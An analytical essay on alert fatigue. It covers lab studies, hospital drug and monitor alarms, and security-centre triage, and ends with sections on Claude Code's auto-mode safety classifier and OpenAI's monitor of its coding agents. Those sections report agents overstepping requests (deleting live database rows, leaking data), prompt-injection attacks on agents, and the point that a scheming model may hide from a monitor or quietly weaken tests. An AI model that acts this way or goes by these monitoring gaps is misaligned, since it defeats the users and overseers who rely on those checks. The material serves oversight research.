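### Alarms in the laboratory

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people's main task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten people answered alarms at roughly the rate that they were true. The others answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

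People who answer alarms only as often as the alarms are true can do worse than if they answered every one. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, and answering a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 while missing a true one counts as a loss of 9. Somebody who answers every alarm loses 0.75 per alarm on average. Somebody who answers a random quarter of them loses about 1.9, because she misses three out of every four true alarms.

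This finding supports withholding useless alerts, since people should answer more of the alerts that remain. But it also suggests a problem with ranking by impact. The most valuable alert in a queue may have a 5% chance of preventing a £5,000 loss, and people who judge alerts by their reliability would ignore nearly all alerts like it. The alert probably has to show how much could be lost as well as how likely the problem is.

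People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

If reviewing alerts works the same way, a filter can help even if it removes some dangers. A reviewer who reads 1,000 alerts with 10 dangers among them would miss about three of the dangers. Suppose a filter passes on only 18 alerts, including nine of the dangers. The filter loses one danger and the reviewer misses 7% of the other nine, for a total of about 1.6 misses.

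Other experiments kept all the alarms but graded them by how likely a problem was. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, had people do a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a problem. An automatic monitor indicated the likelihood of a problem using colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with ordinary on-off ones. People trusted the graded alarms more, followed them more often and did better at both tasks. When people could also check the underlying data, they handled both kinds of alarm better, but with on-off alarms the checking made their other work worse.

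Both experiments graded alarms by likelihood, not by impact. People might use an impact grade just as well, but they might also learn to disregard it, because alarms with a high impact grade would often be false. They trust high likelihood grades because those alarms usually turn out to be true.

### Fewer drug alerts in Dutch intensive care

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact harmfully. Many of these warnings have little use in intensive care, where staff monitor patients continuously and can manage some interactions as they arise. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and Dongelmans (2024) tested whether doctors would give fewer high-risk drug combinations if the software warned them only about those combinations.

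A panel of intensive-care doctors and hospital pharmacists decided which drug-interaction warnings to keep. Under the trial's protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019), an interaction was relevant if it required more than standard monitoring or if doctors should always avoid the combination. This is close to a test of decision impact, because a warning passes only if the right response differs from what the unit would have done anyway. However, the panel judged each interaction for intensive care in general, not for each patient, and the software did not rank the remaining warnings. Bakker (2023) reports in *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* that 40% of the interactions assessed were not relevant in intensive care.

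Nine units began a stepped-wedge trial without the new alerts, and one unit switched to them each month, in random order, until all nine had them. The researchers could therefore compare units that had switched with units that had not, and each unit with its own past. The trial included 9,887 patients, with 4,353 in the control group and 5,534 in units that had switched.

Patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts and 35.6 without them, a raw difference of 26%. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 18%. The adjusted figure is more trustworthy because units that switched early supplied more of the patients under the new alerts, and those units may have used fewer risky combinations all along. Bakker and colleagues had expected a 20% reduction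 when they planned the trial.

It's also hard to tell how much of the 12% came from narrowing the alerts. Five of the units had used a less selective version for four to six years, so the trial removed alerts there, but it introduced them in the other four, which had no such alerts before. If every unit counted equally, the same average could come from a 27% fall in the four units and no change in the five, or from a 22% fall in the five and no change in the four. The first is quite possible, since the protocol cites falls of 15% to 29% from earlier computer systems for preventing interactions.

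At the same time, a researcher trained the doctors in each unit to use the new alerts, which may account for some of the improvement. Each unit had also received two reports comparing how often its patients and patients elsewhere got interacting drugs. Those reports may have improved prescribing before the switch and so made the alerts look less effective. The doctors also knew when their unit had switched.

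The trial's theory was that fewer irrelevant alerts would reduce alert fatigue, but fatigue was not an outcome in the protocol. The closest outcome was how often doctors overrode the relevant alerts. That rate can fall for other reasons, such as the training, and the four units that previously had no alerts had no earlier rate for comparison. Bakker and colleagues also planned interviews, observations and a survey before and after the switch to help explain the result. The trial is therefore good evidence that a package including selective alerts improved prescribing, but much weaker evidence that it did so by reducing fatigue. Bakker also reports better patient monitoring and shorter stays in intensive care.

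*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes that several studies of remedies for alert fatigue have reported fewer alerts and higher acceptance rates, and argues that researchers must also find out whether staff feel less fatigued. It adds that these studies should include junior doctors, who probably suffer more from alert fatigue than senior ones.

In other respects the Dutch trial is stronger than most research on prescribing alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, of which 13 were randomised trials and 56 compared results before and after a change. Only two of the 13 trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal differences.

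Switching whole units also avoids a problem with randomizing, case by case, whether a doctor sees an algorithm's advice. Doctors who get the advice on only some of their cases tire of it less than they would if they got it on every case. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proves, for a simple model of alert fatigue, that case-by-case randomization therefore overstates the benefit of any algorithm that is better than chance. The overstatement grows with the length of the experiment and the strength of the fatigue. In a very long experiment, it is largest for an algorithm that is right 75% of the time. A more accurate algorithm gives bad advice less often, so people tire of it less, and a less accurate one provides less benefit to lose when people start ignoring it.

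### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

In auto mode, a classifier takes over most approvals from the user. Anthropic describes three tiers. The first allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and actions the user has chosen to always allow. The second allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. The third sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

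The classifier has more than 20 default rules for blocking an action, and they concern consequences:

- destroying data, or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- trusting something without good reason, such as running code from an unknown source
- bypassing review, or changing systems that other people share.

The classifier has to judge a command by what it would do, so a harmless-looking script that deletes a database counts as deleting a database. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't sway it towards approval.

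These rules are closer to severity tiers than to a priority score, but the second tier does follow the score's logic. Stopping to approve an edit saves very little if the user can easily undo it.

In the March 2026 tests, the full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the real actions that had gone too far. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic therefore advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review when an agent works on critical infrastructure.

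Later tests used deliberate attacks. After Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed, Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence of what auto mode adds, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even when nothing reviewed their actions. The test provides better evidence about automatic review in general, since attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

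### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared the classifier with people. An outside company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of an ordinary one. Approving it had no real effect.

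The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts also show how much the refusals and blocks overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to only 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both.

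Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session (about 5% after 50 or more prompts) than early on (about 17%), while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved things quickly from the start. It is also fairly reasonable to expect another harmless prompt after 50 harmless ones, as the people in the laboratory did when they matched their responses to the alarms' reliability.

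Fatigue within a session also explains only a small part of the failure. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all testers had done as well as the early group, they would have refused 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, makes no mistakes at the start of the day. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work. If so, months of fewer prompts might help more than a short session can show. Otherwise, cutting the number of prompts would do little unless something also made people examine the remaining ones.

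The prompt itself may be an obstacle, because better ranking would not help users who can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine but can authorise anything inside the script.

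The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer protecting her own database might check more carefully. People who know they are being watched, though, may be more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer can catch every danger by refusing everything. The omission probably doesn't change the comparison, since the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in the March tests.

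### What users do on real projects

Anthropic's usage data come from real work, but users chose their own settings, so differences between groups may have causes other than the settings. Users approved 97% of permission prompts in August, up from 93% in Anthropic's March figures. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole pieces of work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which isn't a reason to refuse a routine command. The comparison doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

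Many users had already stopped reviewing most commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts turned off. The realistic alternative to auto mode was therefore often no review.

Experience may change how people supervise agents as well as how much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, a change that a count of approvals would not show.

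Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that allowed this. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

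These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each system has 100,000 sessions, and the monitoring flags 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions both come to 63 harmful sessions, so auto mode would be no safer per session despite its lower percentage. Flags could well be more common in auto mode, because its sessions run longer and the monitoring may flag attempts that the classifier then blocked. But longer sessions also offer more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Without the flagging rates, the comparison only weakly supports the experiment.

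By 12 November, auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These prompts follow a series of blocked actions, so they are probably much more likely than usual to concern something dangerous. Anthropic gives no figures for how well people judge them. Its experiment replaced the human reviewer with a classifier and did not test whether people do better with fewer, better-ranked prompts.

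### Fewer prompts, chosen by consequence

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is a smaller experiment that tests the effect of showing people fewer prompts. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

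One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the rest to the participants. The third group first wrote rules for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act.

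| | Approve everything | Model filters first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about unrequested actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model's filter comes close to an ideal ranking. It removed eight prompts, all about necessary actions, and kept all seven about unrequested ones. Yet people who saw the shorter list were no better at stopping the seven unrequested actions. They approved slightly more of them, though the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, even before accounting for each person answering seven such prompts. The filter's benefit was saving people time.

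People who wrote their own rules stopped a smaller share of unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve every action (adjusted difference 20 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and their rules allowed the other 15.

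At most part of the explanation is that a "never" rule had already blocked some actions, so the remaining prompts may have been about things this group minded less. Even counting every automatic block as a refusal, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. People also approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. They nonetheless felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

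Yan added people to the group with rules after random assignment ended. Among the 94 who joined before then, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the late additions don't explain it. The groups also differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more.

An unrequested action is not necessarily harmful. In the group that approved everything, 88% of people allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the groups' approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but does not change their order.

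The bigger limitation is that the study could show little about the effects of fatigue or rarity. Participants took about 11 minutes on average, and no real money or data were at risk. Unrequested actions already made up 39% of the full list, so the filter did not make a rare danger common, as it would for a reviewer who sees one danger in 1,000 alerts. Yan's result is evidence that people don't automatically examine prompts more closely when there are fewer of them, but it doesn't rule out that showing fewer prompts would help over weeks of real work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which had 48 people try different ways of confirming an agent's work, also used sessions of only about 15 minutes.

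Security teams would suit a longer test, since their analysts sort large numbers of alerts every day. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a trial with 25 graduate students and 15 working professionals to test whether analysts sort alerts better when the system's signals about how much to trust an alert fit the decision they have to make. The paper leaves the trial to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

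## What deployed alert systems show

Logs from deployed systems cover months of daily work and often millions of alerts, so they can show how people treat alerts over time, which an experiment lasting 11 or 15 minutes can't. But hardly any organisation assigns its alerts at random, so a difference between two hospitals, or between one month and the next, may have causes other than the alerts. Most logs also record only what people clicked, not whether they were right.

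### Drug alerts that doctors could not refuse

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examined 71,350 drug interaction alerts from two academic medical centres over a year. Both centres used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently according to their severity. Clinicians at that centre complied with all of the most severe alerts.

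| Share of alerts that doctors accepted | Centre with tiers | Centre without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe alerts | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts | 29% | 10% |

At the centre with tiers, the most severe alerts were hard stops, meaning the software refused the order. Even a doctor who had stopped reading alerts would have complied, so the 100% does not measure attention. A presentation slide with the same results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, labels them "100% (hard stop) vs 34% (not a hard stop)".

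A hard stop replaces the doctor's judgement with a fixed action, as a bank does when it holds every suspicious payment. It suits drug combinations that are wrong for every patient. If a few patients need the combination, the hard stop harms them, and an acceptance rate of 100% does not measure that harm.

The moderately severe alerts provide better evidence, because doctors at both centres could refuse them. The slide suggests that acceptance was higher at the centre with tiers because fewer alerts interrupted its doctors, which left them less fatigued. That is plausible, but the centres also had different doctors, patients and ordering software. The large number of alerts makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between the centres, but it doesn't separate the effect of tiers from these other differences, because there is only one comparison between a centre with tiers and one without.

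### When an override is the right response

University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, also sorts its alerts into tiers. A group of doctors and pharmacists decided which drug interactions count as "very severe". To override one of these alerts, a doctor has to type a reason and confirm it with a password. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 very severe alerts counted over two years.

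Pharmacists at the hospital checked 14,320 of the overrides and took no action on 96.8%, because they thought the interaction irrelevant or the doctor's reason good. In the other 453 cases they advised the doctor, who usually accepted the advice. If the pharmacists were right, the main problem was the alerts rather than dangerous alarm fatigue among the doctors. But the pharmacists may have made mistakes, since they handled about 23 overrides a day, along with other checks, with staffing equal to half a full-time post.

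Half of the alerts had a single cause. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days before or after a new prescription, so it raised an alert when a doctor switched a patient from one anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) to another, even if the patient never took both at once. Pharmacists checked 8,159 overrides of such alerts and found 88 in which the two prescriptions overlapped. Doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88. A shorter search window for these drugs would remove most of the false alerts.

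The pharmacists' checks also show how much alerts with the same severity label can differ in value.

| Interaction, all labelled "very severe" | Overrides checked | Share in which the pharmacist advised the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Two anticoagulants | 8,159 | 1.1% |
| Two drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm | 3,959 | 3.7% |
| A statin and certain antibiotics | 477 | 12.6% |
| A drug and another that speeds up its breakdown | 107 | 17.8% |

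Among the 23 most common interactions, eight had a rate of at least 8%. Those eight accounted for 9% of the checks but 34% of the advice. A pharmacist short of time could therefore find far more problems per hour by starting with them, although the gap would probably be smaller in another year because their high rates are partly due to chance. The rates don't measure how much harm each correction prevents. An overlap of two anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding, so correcting one may prevent as much harm as correcting several of the others.

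An alert can be useful even if doctors usually override it. Doctors accepted about 4,500 of the very severe alerts, and 88% of the 173 who completed a survey rated the system at least moderately useful. But only about one in ten of those invited replied, and they disagreed about which alerts were useful. Respondents named the alert about two anticoagulants as the least useful kind 56 times and as the most useful kind 53 times.

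A doctor who overrides an alert has not necessarily ignored it. Some of the 20 junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that alerts they dismissed quickly had still made them think. Many recognised familiar alerts by a title or colour and often did not feel fatigued by them. Others were tired by alerts they did read, because working out the right response took so much effort. A hospital's override rate can therefore overstate or understate its doctors' fatigue.

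### Fewer alerts and the attention left for the rest

If unimportant alerts use up attention, people should respond better to the important ones once the others are gone. In January 2014, a hospital in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with only one alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

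That rise could have happened without staff paying more attention. They accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change and 175 of 4,461 after it. If they had already been accepting 175 of about 4,461 severe alerts before the change, the other 14,756 earlier alerts would have been intermediate ones, of which they would have accepted 223, or 1.5%. Removing alerts that staff seldom accept raises the acceptance rate for the rest, even if nobody changes their behaviour. The hospital's earlier records did not separate the two severities, so nobody can check whether this happened.

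Alerts that the hospital didn't change are a better test. Acceptance of warnings about duplicate orders was 7.7% both before and after the change, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. If the change freed any attention, staff didn't give it to these alerts. This comparison is also flawed, because the two periods contain somewhat different orders. An order that triggered both an allergy warning and an intermediate interaction alert entered the single-alert figures only after the change. Staff still received alerts on about one order in six, which may be too many for the cut to make a difference.

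The hospital did not measure harm to patients. In this comparison, the number of accepted interaction alerts fell by more than half. If many of the alerts that were no longer accepted would have prevented harm, patients became less safe even though the acceptance rate improved. A team that judges a cut in alerts by the acceptance rate alone will tend to remove too many.

Comparing clinicians gives more support to the idea of overload. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept a given reminder (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). The number of patients or visits a clinician had each year made no difference.

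The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 19% of them. If clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they receive three per visit, and each extra reminder lowers that rate by 30%, sending more also reduces the total number accepted, from an average of 0.60 per visit with three reminders to 0.56 with four.

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate | Reminders accepted per visit |
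|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.49 |

A simpler explanation fits almost as well. Clinicians may have time to act on about 0.6 reminders per visit, however many appear. Going from three reminders to four would then lower the acceptance rate by 25%, which is within the confidence interval. Under either explanation, an extra reminder mostly displaces another, so the order in which clinicians see them matters a great deal.

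This reasoning assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians who received more of them may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable, and adjusting for the number of illnesses patients had might not fully correct for that. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation.

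About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in a clinician's share of repeats. Repeats are a good candidate for removal, because clinicians seldom learn anything new from a second identical reminder.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no sign of desensitisation, since acceptance did not start high and then decline. But a typical clinician in the study already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so any general loss of interest may have happened earlier. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

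The Dutch trial of selective drug alerts in intensive care remains stronger evidence than any of these studies, because it randomised the order in which units switched to them and measured what doctors prescribed.

### Quieter monitors and unchanged nurses

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure or oxygen goes outside set limits. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to reduce the number of alarms in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the United States. The staff retrained the nurses and changed the default settings for 17 measurements. They also switched off several alarms for irregular heartbeats, including one that duplicated another, and set the monitors to average oxygen readings over ten seconds so that a momentary dip would not set off an alarm.

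Over the next ten weeks, alarms fell by a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. The nurses' attitudes hardly changed. Of the 24 who answered a survey both before and after, no more than six changed their answer to any question, and Sowan and colleagues had decided that fewer than eight changed answers would not be meaningful.

This may be because alarms were still frequent. In the alarm log, nearly all of the reduction came from the heartbeat alarms that staff had switched off. Blood pressure alarms fell only from 38.1 to 33.7 per patient per day, and oxygen alarms rose slightly despite the averaging. Together, these two kinds made up about three quarters of the remaining alarms. The average time between alarms on a patient's monitor rose from 16 to 24 minutes, so a nurse with two patients would still hear one every 12 minutes.

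The survey results don't rule out that fewer alarms reduce fatigue. The survey collected general opinions, such as whether nuisance alarms are common, and a nurse could reasonably still say they are at 59 alarms a day. It did not measure how quickly or how well nurses responded, and with 24 nurses it could have missed a modest improvement. The unit had also moved to a new building and received new monitors less than three months earlier. The nurses still complained that the monitors were hard to use, which may also have affected their answers.

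Newer studies have much the same weaknesses. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026) reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025 in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, most of them local improvement projects or observational research. In one, nurses adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15%, and non-actionable alarms fell by up to 43%. In another, fitting the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms. Ferreira and colleagues point out that hardly any of the studies measured what happened to patients, and cite an earlier meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

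An increase in alarms is not necessarily a failure. Tighter limits for a patient whose blood pressure must not drop will produce more alarms, and those may be the ones most worth answering. A badly adjusted monitor can also produce more alarms, so the count alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### How security centres rank their queues

Security operations centres watch an organisation's computers for attacks, and they have gone further than hospitals in ranking alerts by likely consequence. According to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a common method combines several kinds of evidence into one score:

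- the alert's own severity and the detector's confidence
- how important the affected machine is, and whether it has known weaknesses
- the user's privileges and recent behaviour
- matches with the known methods of attackers
- other alerts close to it in time.

An alert on a server that controls everybody's passwords thus ranks above the same alert on a spare laptop. The method depends on knowing what each machine is, so Ndichu and colleagues warn that organisations without a machine inventory are unlikely to benefit.

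The survey covers 87 core studies, but only nine used real alerts from working centres or tested a system in use. Four of those nine share authors with the survey, although colleagues without that conflict of interest graded them. Two of the 26 studies on ranking and triage used real alert data. One reported a lower false alarm rate and the other a more efficient queue, each in a single setting, but neither result shows that analysts stopped more attacks.

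Good data are hard to find because real attacks are rare. In one centre's records, about 1 alert in 10,000 was linked to a true attack. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset of real alerts that includes analysts' decisions and details of their investigations and covers a long enough period to test a ranking properly.

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) reports results from a much larger system, Microsoft Defender, which ranks incidents (groups of related alerts) for tens of thousands of customers. The ranking matters because large organisations can receive up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve half of them, according to an earlier estimate cited in the paper.

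The program breaks each incident into components, such as the detector that raised the alert, the attack method and any critical machine involved. It then adds up a score for each component:

incident score = Σ rarity × expert weight × repetition.

Rarity is log[(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)], where *N* is the number of incidents in the past 30 days and *n* is the number that contain the component. A component found in 1 incident in 1,000 counts about ten times as much as one found in half of them. For an incident of average length, repetition is 3*f*/(*f* + 2), where *f* is how often the component appears. Ten appearances count only 2.5 times as much as one, so a detector that fires repeatedly can't push an incident to the top. The expert weight is normally 1, but Microsoft's security researchers can set it anywhere from 0.1 to 2. They mostly use it to lower the score of components that are rare but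 unimportant.

Without the expert weights, the ranking would depend largely on how unusual each incident is. Freitas and colleagues tested how much the weights add. Security researchers read the whole queue at each of 1,000 organisations, without seeing any program's ranking, and chose the incidents that analysts should investigate first. They considered urgency, possible damage to the business, and whether the organisation had already contained the problem. The table shows how many of each method's top ten incidents were also in the researchers' top ten.

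| Order of the queue | Share of the top ten that matched the researchers' choice |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| Newest first | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
| Severity | 52.1% |
| Rarity and repetition, with a limit on rare components per alert | 79.3% |
| The same, with expert weights | 92.8% |

Rarity did much better than severity labels, which differ from one security product to another. But knowing which rare things matter added another 13.5 percentage points. This supports ranking by likely consequence rather than by rarity alone, at least if the researchers' choices are a good guide to consequence. Those choices may agree with the program partly because security researchers also helped design it and set its weights. The choices are also opinions about what deserves attention, and nobody checked them against the damage each incident caused.

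Evidence about analysts is much weaker. Freitas and colleagues compared the program's top ten incidents with the top ten by severity in queues from 92,094 organisations. Analysts opened the details of the program's choices 5.8% more often. The gap is small partly because the comparison included only incidents with a high score or a high severity label, so the two lists overlapped by about 80%. Where the lists differed, analysts opened the program's choices 56% more often.

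But the analysts saw the queue in the program's order. People tend to open what is at the top of a list, so the program's choices would have had an advantage even if they were no more important. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a causal estimate. Randomly assigning each organisation to one order or the other would remove the problem.

Users kept the program's order in 97.4% of sessions, but that order was the default, and people often leave defaults alone. Of the 17 customers who answered a survey, ten said the scores reflected priority, six said they partly did, and one said they didn't. All 17 found the listed reasons for each score helpful. These figures don't measure whether analysts contained attacks sooner or missed fewer of them.

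Researchers can measure analysts' work. Ndichu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 149 novices using Microsoft's AI assistant for security work were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, and participants knew whether they had the assistant. The trial tested help with investigating incidents, not the order in which analysts saw them.

### Checks on training data at Meta

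The engineers at Meta who silenced their alert for missing values faced a choice similar to the hospitals', because a check on training data can keep an outdated model in use if it blocks retraining too often, or let a model trained on broken data replace a good one if it blocks too rarely.

Shankar and colleagues at Meta built a check called GATE to replace the older methods. It summarises each new batch of data with several quality measures and compares the summary with those of earlier batches. On Instagram data, the share of GATE's alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times the baseline method's. If 20% of the baseline's alerts were correct, for example, 42% of GATE's would be, and engineers would get about 1.4 false alerts for each true one instead of four.

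This improvement is closer to decision impact than most gains in detection, because Meta judges data by their effect on a retrained model. But the result doesn't show how people respond to the alerts. Engineers who have learned to silence one alert may silence its replacement too, until they have seen it be right several times.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that monitors the AI agents its staff use to write code. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in a session. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security staff reviewed. Many came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the top alert level, which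 is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues hidden aims.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Even if each took an hour to investigate, one person could nearly keep up. Reviewers are therefore much less likely to suffer from alarm fatigue here than hospital staff or Claude Code users who approve one command after another. Sorting by severity clearly reduced the reviewers' work. Whether it sent them the right cases depends on what was in the sessions it did not escalate.

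The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would recognise scheming. A model that schemes has a reason to hide it, so the worst cases may also be the hardest to detect. Most hospital alarms do not have this problem, because the conditions they detect involve no deliberate concealment. Millions of sessions without an alert are good evidence against open misbehaviour but much weaker evidence against hidden misbehaviour.

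OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others they had not reported. This is a useful check, because missing problems that employees could see for themselves would be a clear failure. But it doesn't give a miss rate, because employees report only what they notice, and those interactions are probably also easy for the monitor to detect.

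In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions in which agents misbehave, 100 involve blatant misbehaviour, such as deleting a colleague's files, and 900 involve subtle misbehaviour, such as quietly weakening a test.

| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with misbehaviour | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 270 | 370 |
| Missed by the monitor | 0 | 630 | 630 |

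The monitor flags all 20 sessions that employees reported, because they reported only blatant misbehaviour. It also flags 350 unreported sessions, but misses 63% of the misbehaviour overall.

The number of reports also matters. Even if employees had reported a random sample of misbehaviour, 20 reports, all flagged by the monitor, would be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 14%, and ten with a rate as high as 26%.

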